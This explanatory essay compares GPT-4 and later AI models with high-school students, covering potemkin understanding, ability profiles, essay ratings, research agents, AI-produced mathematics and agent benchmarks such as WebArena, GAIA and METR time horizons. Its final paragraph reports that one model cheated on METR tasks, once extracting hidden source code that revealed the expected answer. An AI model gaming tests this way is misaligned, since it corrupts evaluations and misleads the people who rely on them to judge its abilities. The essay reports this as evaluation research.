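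A model might misunderstand things in ways that no person does. It could then answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail at something easy for any person who had answered them. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, said to be fronts with nothing behind them. In their best example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not fit it, and when asked, said that they did not rhyme.

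To see how common this was, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether examples fitted it, write their own examples under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. Some of the material came from recent poetry competitions, economics doctoral students and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.

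| Task | Failure rate, all seven models | Failure rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples (1 = guessing) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A guesser would get half of the yes-or-no questions in the first row wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal to 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong, which is still a lot given that they had just produced a correct definition.

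The researchers say that a person who understood the concept would not fail in these ways, and they print examples. This is their judgment, since they did not give the same tasks to people. Plenty of students can recite a definition of Pareto optimality but can't construct a case of it, so a correct definition doesn't show that they understand the concept. The researchers anticipated this objection and also looked at cases where a model had both defined a concept and judged several examples correctly. The model was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right, which is harder to explain by comparison with such students.

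In another, automated test, a model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Across all the models tested, the marking was wrong by this standard about 31 per cent of the time. A simpler check asked models whether examples they had just produced really were examples. Gemini 2.0 was among the more consistent models on this check but did worst on the automated test, while GPT-4o was the least consistent on the check but did better than most on the test. If both measure incoherent understanding, their results should agree more closely, so the construct validity of potemkin tests needs checking too.

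GPT-4 was not among the seven models tested, and newer ones have since replaced them all. But it seemed to fail in the same way on Caplan's economics midterm, where it could state economists' arguments but failed to apply supply and demand. Real AP exams also require students to apply concepts, so they protect against potemkins better than definitions alone. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95 per cent on one set of AP questions will probably get about 95 per cent on another. An exam score is a good predictor of other exam scores, but it may not predict performance on other tasks.

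### The evidence for a general ability in models

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, called *g*, which underlies more specific abilities such as memory and reasoning. If models showed the same pattern, a high exam score would be a sign of broad ability.

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied psychologists' statistical methods to benchmark results, while Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced many benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities and used them to predict performance on new tasks. Such predictions would not work if each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill.

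It is hard to tell what the common factor is. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that in both approaches the factor largely stands in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a calculation that looks for what the scores have in common finds size. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the factor reflects the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of data.

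A factor that tracks a model's size also tracks its reasoning if larger models reason better because they are larger. Kearns's statistical model lets a language model's size influence its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns's model was fitted to a large set of leaderboard results, the single dominant factor disappeared, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method based on Ruan's work. So language models seem to differ in separate capabilities as well as in size, and benchmarks can detect those capabilities.

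But a factor that ranks models against each other may not show how any of them compares with a person. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam and complete 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the tasks in an office job. Their exam scores and job performance are perfectly correlated. If students who score 60 on the exam complete half of the tasks, the middle model equals them on the exam but does less than a third as much of the work. The correlation would also be perfect if the models completed 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the tasks, and then the middle model would equal the students at the job too. So the correlation can't show whether a model that equals students on the exam also equals them at the job.

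The same goes for scales that combine many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162.5. The scale is useful for judging how fast models are improving, but no score on it corresponds to finishing high school. Marcus complained that Aschenbrenner's chart simply had the school stages written beside a scale like this.

Sühr and colleagues add that models' rankings can stay stable when their scores do not. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures, the models kept almost the same order, but their accuracy changed substantially. The order also tends to hold only among models trained on the same data. People have not had the same training as GPT-4, so there is little reason to expect it to match them on one test because it matched them on another.

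### A profile instead of a grade

If a single score is misleading, we can score different abilities separately instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well or badly on. Most modern intelligence tests follow it. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in all of them would score 100.

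| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Math | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a rule nobody has stated | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
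| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil, without making up facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Say what is odd about a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

School exams test the first three abilities most. GPT-4 got 18 of the 30 points for these (60 per cent), but only 9 of the 70 points for the other seven (13 per cent). GPT-5 got 97 per cent of the points for the first group and 40 per cent for the second. Exam results alone therefore make both models look far more capable than their scores across all ten abilities do.

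Long-term storage is the clearest case. Schools don't give marks for remembering on Tuesday what the teacher said on Monday, because nearly every student can do it to some extent. Both models scored zero on long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a kind of amnesia and say that developers hide it by feeding the model huge amounts of text each time it is used. They think this workaround fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

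The individual scores deserve some caution. GPT-4 got 0 out of 2 for calculus, despite its 4 on the AP calculus exam. It could plainly do some calculus, so the zero presumably means it was too unreliable to earn the points. It also got full marks for writing, on tasks such as a paragraph about the benefits of exercise, after getting a 2 on both AP English exams, so two writing tests can evidently measure quite different things. The zero for vision applies to GPT-4 as a text-only system, although OpenAI also had a version that accepted images.

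Hendrycks and colleagues also don't provide a fixed set of questions. They describe the tasks, give examples, and let graders use the best tests available, so different graders can arrive at different totals. They consider this an advantage because a fixed set of questions tends to cover only part of the ability it is meant to test, but letting graders choose the tests also makes the totals hard to check.

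Then there is the question of how to add up the points. The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and they warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He uses a family of averages instead:

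M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the scores for the separate abilities. When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

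His objection is sound, but the new figures depend on how he handles zeros. The formula fails on them for some values of *p*, so he replaces each zero with one in a million. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, when the true value is zero. Replacing the zeros with 1 per cent would give nearly 40. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 18 and 10 per cent. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so this is the sort of coincidence that Sühr and colleagues warn about.

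Other critics dispute the choice of abilities. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the definition broken because it applies a theory of human minds to machines. This is the measurement-invariance objection again. The ten abilities are a good summary of how people differ from one another, but models may differ in other ways. A human-centred list is still reasonable here, since the claim is that GPT-4 resembles a human student. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains of the theory they started with, including touch, smell and bodily movement, at least some of which a lifeguard needs.

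The totals also don't translate into a school grade. The table has no column for a high-school student, and a score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which many educated adults would not do. A smart seventeen-year-old would probably lose points for knowledge and calculus but get most of the points for memory, sight and hearing. GPT-4 had nearly the opposite profile. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no comparable scores to show whether later models have closed the memory gap.

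*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds another gap, which matters more for practical competence. The definition does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. In all the sample tasks above, someone has already decided what needs doing and put it into words, but the new employee in the stockroom has to do that part too.

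## Does writing a good essay show the ability to do original work?

Teachers often take a good essay as a sign that a student can think independently, because the writer has to decide what to argue and how. Marcus treated essay writing and original work as separate abilities. He accepted that GPT-4 could write average term papers, but not that it could do original work, such as a science-fair project.

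### What teachers thought of GPT-4's essays

*AI, write an essay for me* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first large tests of GPT-4's essays outside OpenAI. The researchers took 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, from an online forum where students post essays for feedback. Each topic came with one student's essay, and ChatGPT wrote two more, one using GPT-3.5 and one using GPT-4. The prompt asked only for about 200 words on the topic.

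Then 111 secondary-school teachers rated the 270 essays without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all the teachers read six essays each, and they gave each essay 0 to 6 points on each of seven criteria.

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
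| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| **Overall** | **3.69** | **4.36** | **4.68** |

GPT-4 beat the students on every criterion, by about one point overall. Its lead was largest in language mastery, as we would expect, since the students were not native English speakers and had posted their essays to get help. Its lead in logic is harder to explain that way, although teachers with about five minutes per essay may have scored logic somewhat higher when the writing was fluent.

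These results can be consistent with GPT-4's 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams because the tasks were different. An essay on cooperation needs no special knowledge, and almost any sensible argument will do. Most AP English questions are about particular texts, such as how a speaker persuades an audience or what a poem's images contribute. A fluent but general answer to these earns few marks, and multiple-choice questions about such texts make up nearly half the grade.

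GPT-4 was also compared with different students. AP students have usually spent a year preparing, most of them in their first language. The same essay could be better than one posted by a language learner and still fall short of the AP standard.

The prompts can't explain the difference, because OpenAI gave GPT-4 more help, including a top-scoring sample essay. The marking might explain some of it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Herbold and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not published the AP essays, their marks on each criterion, or how closely its graders agreed.

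The teachers' ratings support what Marcus had already granted, but they are weaker evidence about term papers than about short essays. Herbold and colleagues note that invented facts were not a problem in their test because the topics hardly depended on facts. A model has many more chances to make something up in a ten-page paper with references. None of the seven criteria measured originality.

### How alike are essays by the same model?

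All the ChatGPT essays in the study began their final section with "In conclusion", and most opened with a similar general statement that reused the topic's wording. The students followed the usual structure more loosely. The pattern is obvious to someone who reads all ninety ChatGPT essays, but a teacher who reads only one has no reason to notice it.

*ArguGPT* (2023) similarly found that 43 English instructors correctly judged whether a person or a GPT model had written an essay only 62 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent after they had seen the answers to a first round. A program trained on the same kind of essays was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The models' writing must therefore differ from people's in regular ways that are hard to see in a single essay.

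GPT-4's essays may repeat ideas as well as wording. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays from the year before. Each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay, even after the researchers changed the prompts and settings to get more variety from the model.

This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because the human essays came from many people with different lives, while GPT-4's all came from one model with no life to describe. A person who had to write hundreds of admissions essays would repeat themselves too. The result means that thirty students will probably come up with more ideas than GPT-4 would if asked thirty times, but it doesn't show that any single GPT-4 essay was less original than a typical applicant's.

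Training on people's ratings may be part of the cause. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) looked at essays that people wrote with a model's suggestions. Essays written with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, were more alike than the others. InstructGPT's suggestions were also less varied than those of GPT-3, which had no such training. If raters tend to prefer the same kind of answer, a model trained on their ratings will produce more of it.

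Some researchers have overstated the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models in general give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, the models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the metaphors did not fall into two groups. They also objected that the earlier paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since texts on the same topic naturally resemble each other more than texts on different topics. Some of the similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but better prompts reliably reduced it.

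### What does original work ask of a student?

A student doing an original project has to find an unanswered question small enough to tackle. They need a method, and when it fails, as first methods usually do, they have to decide whether to repair it or try something else. The project should produce something new to the field. An essay assignment supplies the question, and no experiment can prove an essay about cooperation wrong, so the writer gets little practice in dealing with failure.

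Hannah Cairo did original mathematical research at 17. In 2025 she published a counterexample to the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, a claim about how waves combine that specialists had been trying to prove for about forty years. She came across it through homework for a university course. After months of trying to prove it, she understood why her attempts kept failing and used that to construct a case where it fails.

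Matteo Paz won a national science competition for high-school students in the same year. With a mentor at Caltech, he wrote a machine-learning program that searched the archive of a NASA space telescope for objects that change in brightness. The program found about 1.5 million candidates.

Few adults could do what these exceptional students did. An ordinary science-fair project requires much less. A student might grow beans under red and blue light, using a method from a book, to answer a question that scientists settled long ago. The student's measurements are new, but little else is. Judges reward careful work and a clear explanation.

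Marcus's phrase "original work" could mean either kind of project. If it means work like Cairo's, GPT-4 fails the test, but so do nearly all smart high-school students. If it means work like the bean project, GPT-4 could probably have suggested the question, planned the experiment and written the report, but someone else would have had to grow the beans.

### Good ideas on paper

Researchers can test a model's ideas separately from its ability to carry them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language technology to propose one research project each. The specialists had ten days and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. All the projects were about better ways to prompt language models.

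Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, proposed projects on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise the source by its writing, and 79 specialists rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.84. The difference held up in three statistical tests. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

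The specialists probably did not submit their best ideas. Most had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's rankings to predict which ideas the other would rank high or low, the predictions were right 56 per cent of the time, only a little better than chance.

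The model also had far more attempts. It produced 4,000 ideas for each topic, and an automatic ranking picked the best. Only about 200 were clearly different from one another, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each received one at random, without knowing whether it came from a specialist or the model. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from the specialists and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the central method. A new group of reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

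| Average rating (1 to 10) | Specialists' ideas, proposed | Specialists' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, proposed | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The specialists' ideas kept most of their ratings, while the model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The model's larger drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model's ideas also ended with lower ratings than the specialists' on every measure, but with only 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

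The rule against changing the method may have made both kinds of idea look worse than they would in practice, where a researcher who finds in the first week that an idea doesn't work will normally change it. But the rule applied equally to both kinds, so it doesn't by itself explain why the scores for the model's ideas fell further.

A research proposal is a kind of essay, and reviewers can only judge whether it sounds new and likely to work. The model's proposals sounded better in these ways than specialists' proposals, but its projects turned out no better. In this study, a proposal's high rating was weak evidence that the project would turn out well. Among the model's ideas, the ones reviewers found more exciting as proposals even tended to turn out less exciting.

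### A week to answer a research question

People did the work in Si's experiments, but by 2026 agents could attempt a whole project themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent received each paper's main question, but not the paper or its findings. The researchers who wrote the originals then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The answers were not online, so contamination was not a problem.

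One question was how a language model's personality traits are organised and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra money for computing, and full web access.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the experiments were poorly chosen, the conclusions did not follow, and the writing was very hard to understand.

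The agents nonetheless did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results were in, nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The agent ran into trouble when those ideas failed. In the project on personality traits, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It used the remaining 110 hours to write a paper claiming that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that claim "a huge leap".

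The agents also got repeated warnings from a separate AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. When Cairo's proofs failed, she switched to looking for a counterexample, but neither agent made a change that large after the first day. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

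Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, in case their own setup had caused the problems. This agent had the opposite problem with money and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had most of the same faults, although the agent did find real data to test on.

Two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. The lead researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that this may have affected their interpretation. They also required the agents to hand in a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had failed. But they published the reviews, and the graders' main complaints were about the choice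 of experiments, which more money or time would not obviously have improved.

### Hundreds of new theorems

The evidence from mathematics is very different. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company later described ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

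The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These small counts don't measure how many errors remain, because few people had read the manuscripts closely. Aaronson wrote that day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

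Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worried about those without a Lean proof.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to check that the statement in the code is the one they care about. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean proof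 probably did solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's.

OpenAI set up a committee of five outside physicists to do this kind of checking for a later result. The company had said that its model had proved the first half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The committee compared the Lean code with the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

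On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

If even a modest share of these results hold, models have produced original mathematics far beyond what any high-school student could do. It is less clear how much of the rest of the research they did. Most of the announced problems were already well known, so someone else had found the questions and shown why they mattered. Infobae reported that several mathematicians suspected the model had proposed some of the more obscure problems itself, and that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

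The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this doesn't make the proof unoriginal. But two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

We also know little about the failures. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wanted the company to also publish the problems the model could not solve. Kirgis and colleagues chose two questions in advance and reported both outcomes. An agent that solved one problem in ten would probably have failed both of Kirgis's questions, and would still have produced hundreds of papers from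 4,000 problems.

The difference in subject probably matters too. A proof is right or wrong, and a program can often check it, so a model can try many approaches and keep one that passes. In AI research, no program can check whether an experiment was worth doing or whether six failed attempts justify giving up. But the two cases also involved different models, and nobody outside OpenAI can give its mathematics model a research question like the ones Kirgis and colleagues used.

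Many of the new manuscripts are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Another mathematician said he would have thrown one straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). In 2023, GPT-4 wrote essays that teachers liked but that contributed nothing new to any field. By late 2026, a model could apparently prove new theorems in papers that specialists could hardly read. In models, at least, good writing and original work can clearly occur without each other, and a teacher who judged either model's originality by its prose would have been wrong.

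### Was Marcus right about the science fair?

The essays that teachers rated so highly did not reveal how limited GPT-4-level systems were at original work. GPT-4 could propose a project and help with the report, but by Aschenbrenner's own estimate it could work coherently only for the equivalent of a few minutes of human effort. Ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, still needed about a hundred hours of a researcher's work each, and then turned out no better than the specialists' own.

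His mathematics example no longer works for the systems of 2026, and his other example of students' original work, computer systems, is weaker too. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app by itself. This shows that the agent could carry out a software project alone, but not that the app was an original idea.

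Marcus still has a point about judgment in experimental research, but the failures in Kirgis's study don't show that agents are worse than high-school students. NeurIPS reviewers would almost certainly reject a paper by a student who had a week to answer either question. An ordinary science fair has a much lower standard, and the agents' papers might do quite well there. In both papers, the agents honestly reported that their first ideas had failed and included code to reproduce every result. A good student with 110 hours left might have asked a teacher whether the experiments had been a fair test. An AI reviewer told the agent that they had not, but the agent kept revising the same paper.

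## Could GPT-4 finish a task of many steps on a computer?

The first agents based on GPT-4 usually failed at tasks that take a person about two minutes. They worked on the same principle as the agents that wrote the rejected research papers, but those later agents had six days and some of the best models of 2026.

A language model only produces text, so it can't click a button or open a file by itself. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model outputs the name of an action. The scaffold carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model then outputs another. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

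### Errands on copies of real websites

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site where programmers share code, and the control panel of an online store. They wrote 812 tasks for agents, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums by finding them on Wikipedia, locating them on a map, working out a short route, and writing it into a file on the code-sharing site.

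At each step, GPT-4 received the goal, its last action, and the current page as text, with a number for every button and link. It wrote out some reasoning and then one action, such as clicking on item 1582. It could take at most 30 actions per task. GPT-4 could complete the task in any way, because only the result was marked. If the task was to post a question on the forum, for example, a program checked whether the post was there.

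GPT-4 completed 14 per cent of the tasks. Five graduate students in computer science tried a sample of 170 and completed 78 per cent, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of the students' failures were slips such as giving the distance of a trip when the task asked for the time.

These students knew more about such websites than most people. Zhou and colleagues note that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add one's changes to a shared program). A smart high-school student could surely find the last shampoo order, but might do worse on the programmers' site. Nobody gave the tasks to high-school students, so we can't say how far behind them GPT-4 was.

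One sentence in the prompt caused many of GPT-4's failures. It told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible, because a few were. GPT-4 gave up on 55 per cent of the possible tasks and scored 12 per cent overall. It scored 14 per cent in a second test without that sentence.

GPT-4 also overlooked things on the page. Asked to name the best-selling product of 2022, it took the answer from a list of recent sales on the home page and never opened the sales report. In another task, it kept typing a search term into a box that already contained it until the run ended. It was inconsistent even on tasks that differed only in a detail, such as whether to copy one particular project or all of Facebook's projects. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 groups of such tasks, and GPT-4 completed every task in only four.

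Later agents did much better. *WebOperator* (2025) lists scores of 35.5 per cent for an agent that still used GPT-4 but had a better scaffold, and 53.0 per cent for one that used GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o and would very probably score higher.

### Questions that are easy for people

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. Exam writers, by contrast, look for questions that many people will get wrong. One *GAIA* question asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and a stomach bacterium, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question found the answer, 90, in eight minutes and recorded eight steps, including searching the site, opening the list of clinical trials, checking the dates and finding the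 number in a table.

The questions come in three levels, depending mainly on how many steps and tools they need. GPT-4 was tested on them with and without plugins, which are add-ons that let it browse the web, read files or run calculations.

| Level | People | People's average time | GPT-4 with plugins | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (146 questions) | 94% | 6.8 minutes | 30% | 9% |
| 2 (245 questions) | 92% | 10.5 minutes | 10% | 3% |
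| 3 (75 questions) | 87% | 17.7 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | **92%** | | **15%** | **4%** |

The score with plugins slightly overstates GPT-4's ability, because the researchers chose the plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, got 14 per cent on Level 1. On Level 2 it got less than 1 per cent, which was worse than GPT-4 with no tools.

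The human score is also inflated, because it leaves out most of the questions that confused people. Two new people checked each question, and if they disagreed with the expected answer for any reason other than a slip, Mialon and colleagues repaired the question or dropped it. They kept only 68 per cent of the questions unchanged. But this inflation can't explain a gap as large as 92 to 15 per cent.

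The people were working-age adults in the United States, apparently all with at least a bachelor's degree. But the questions rarely need expert knowledge, so a smart high-school student with a web browser would probably have scored much closer to 92 than to 15.

By October 2025, the best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8 per cent, by an agent running on Claude Opus 4. That test used the 165 questions whose answers are public, so contamination may have raised the score. Claude Opus 4 is now well over a year old, and current models have probably closed more of the gap.

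### How METR measures the length of a task

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of how long a task an AI model can manage, called the time horizon. Scores such as GPT-4's 15 per cent on one test and 14 per cent on another don't show this. Most of the researchers worked at METR, a group in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do.

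They begin by timing people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. For each one, METR takes an average of the times of the people who succeeded. (It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow person.)

The model then tries the same tasks as an agent. METR now runs it six times on each task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that the original study used about eight runs.

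METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.6, a model has a 65 per cent chance of completing a task half as long as its horizon and a 35 per cent chance of completing one twice as long.

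METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4's horizon as 3.5 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. This is close to Aschenbrenner's guess that GPT-4 could work coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for several other models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
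| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, though they suspected that progress had sped up in 2024.

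The latest figures are very uncertain. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

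A month later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts runs in which it cheated.

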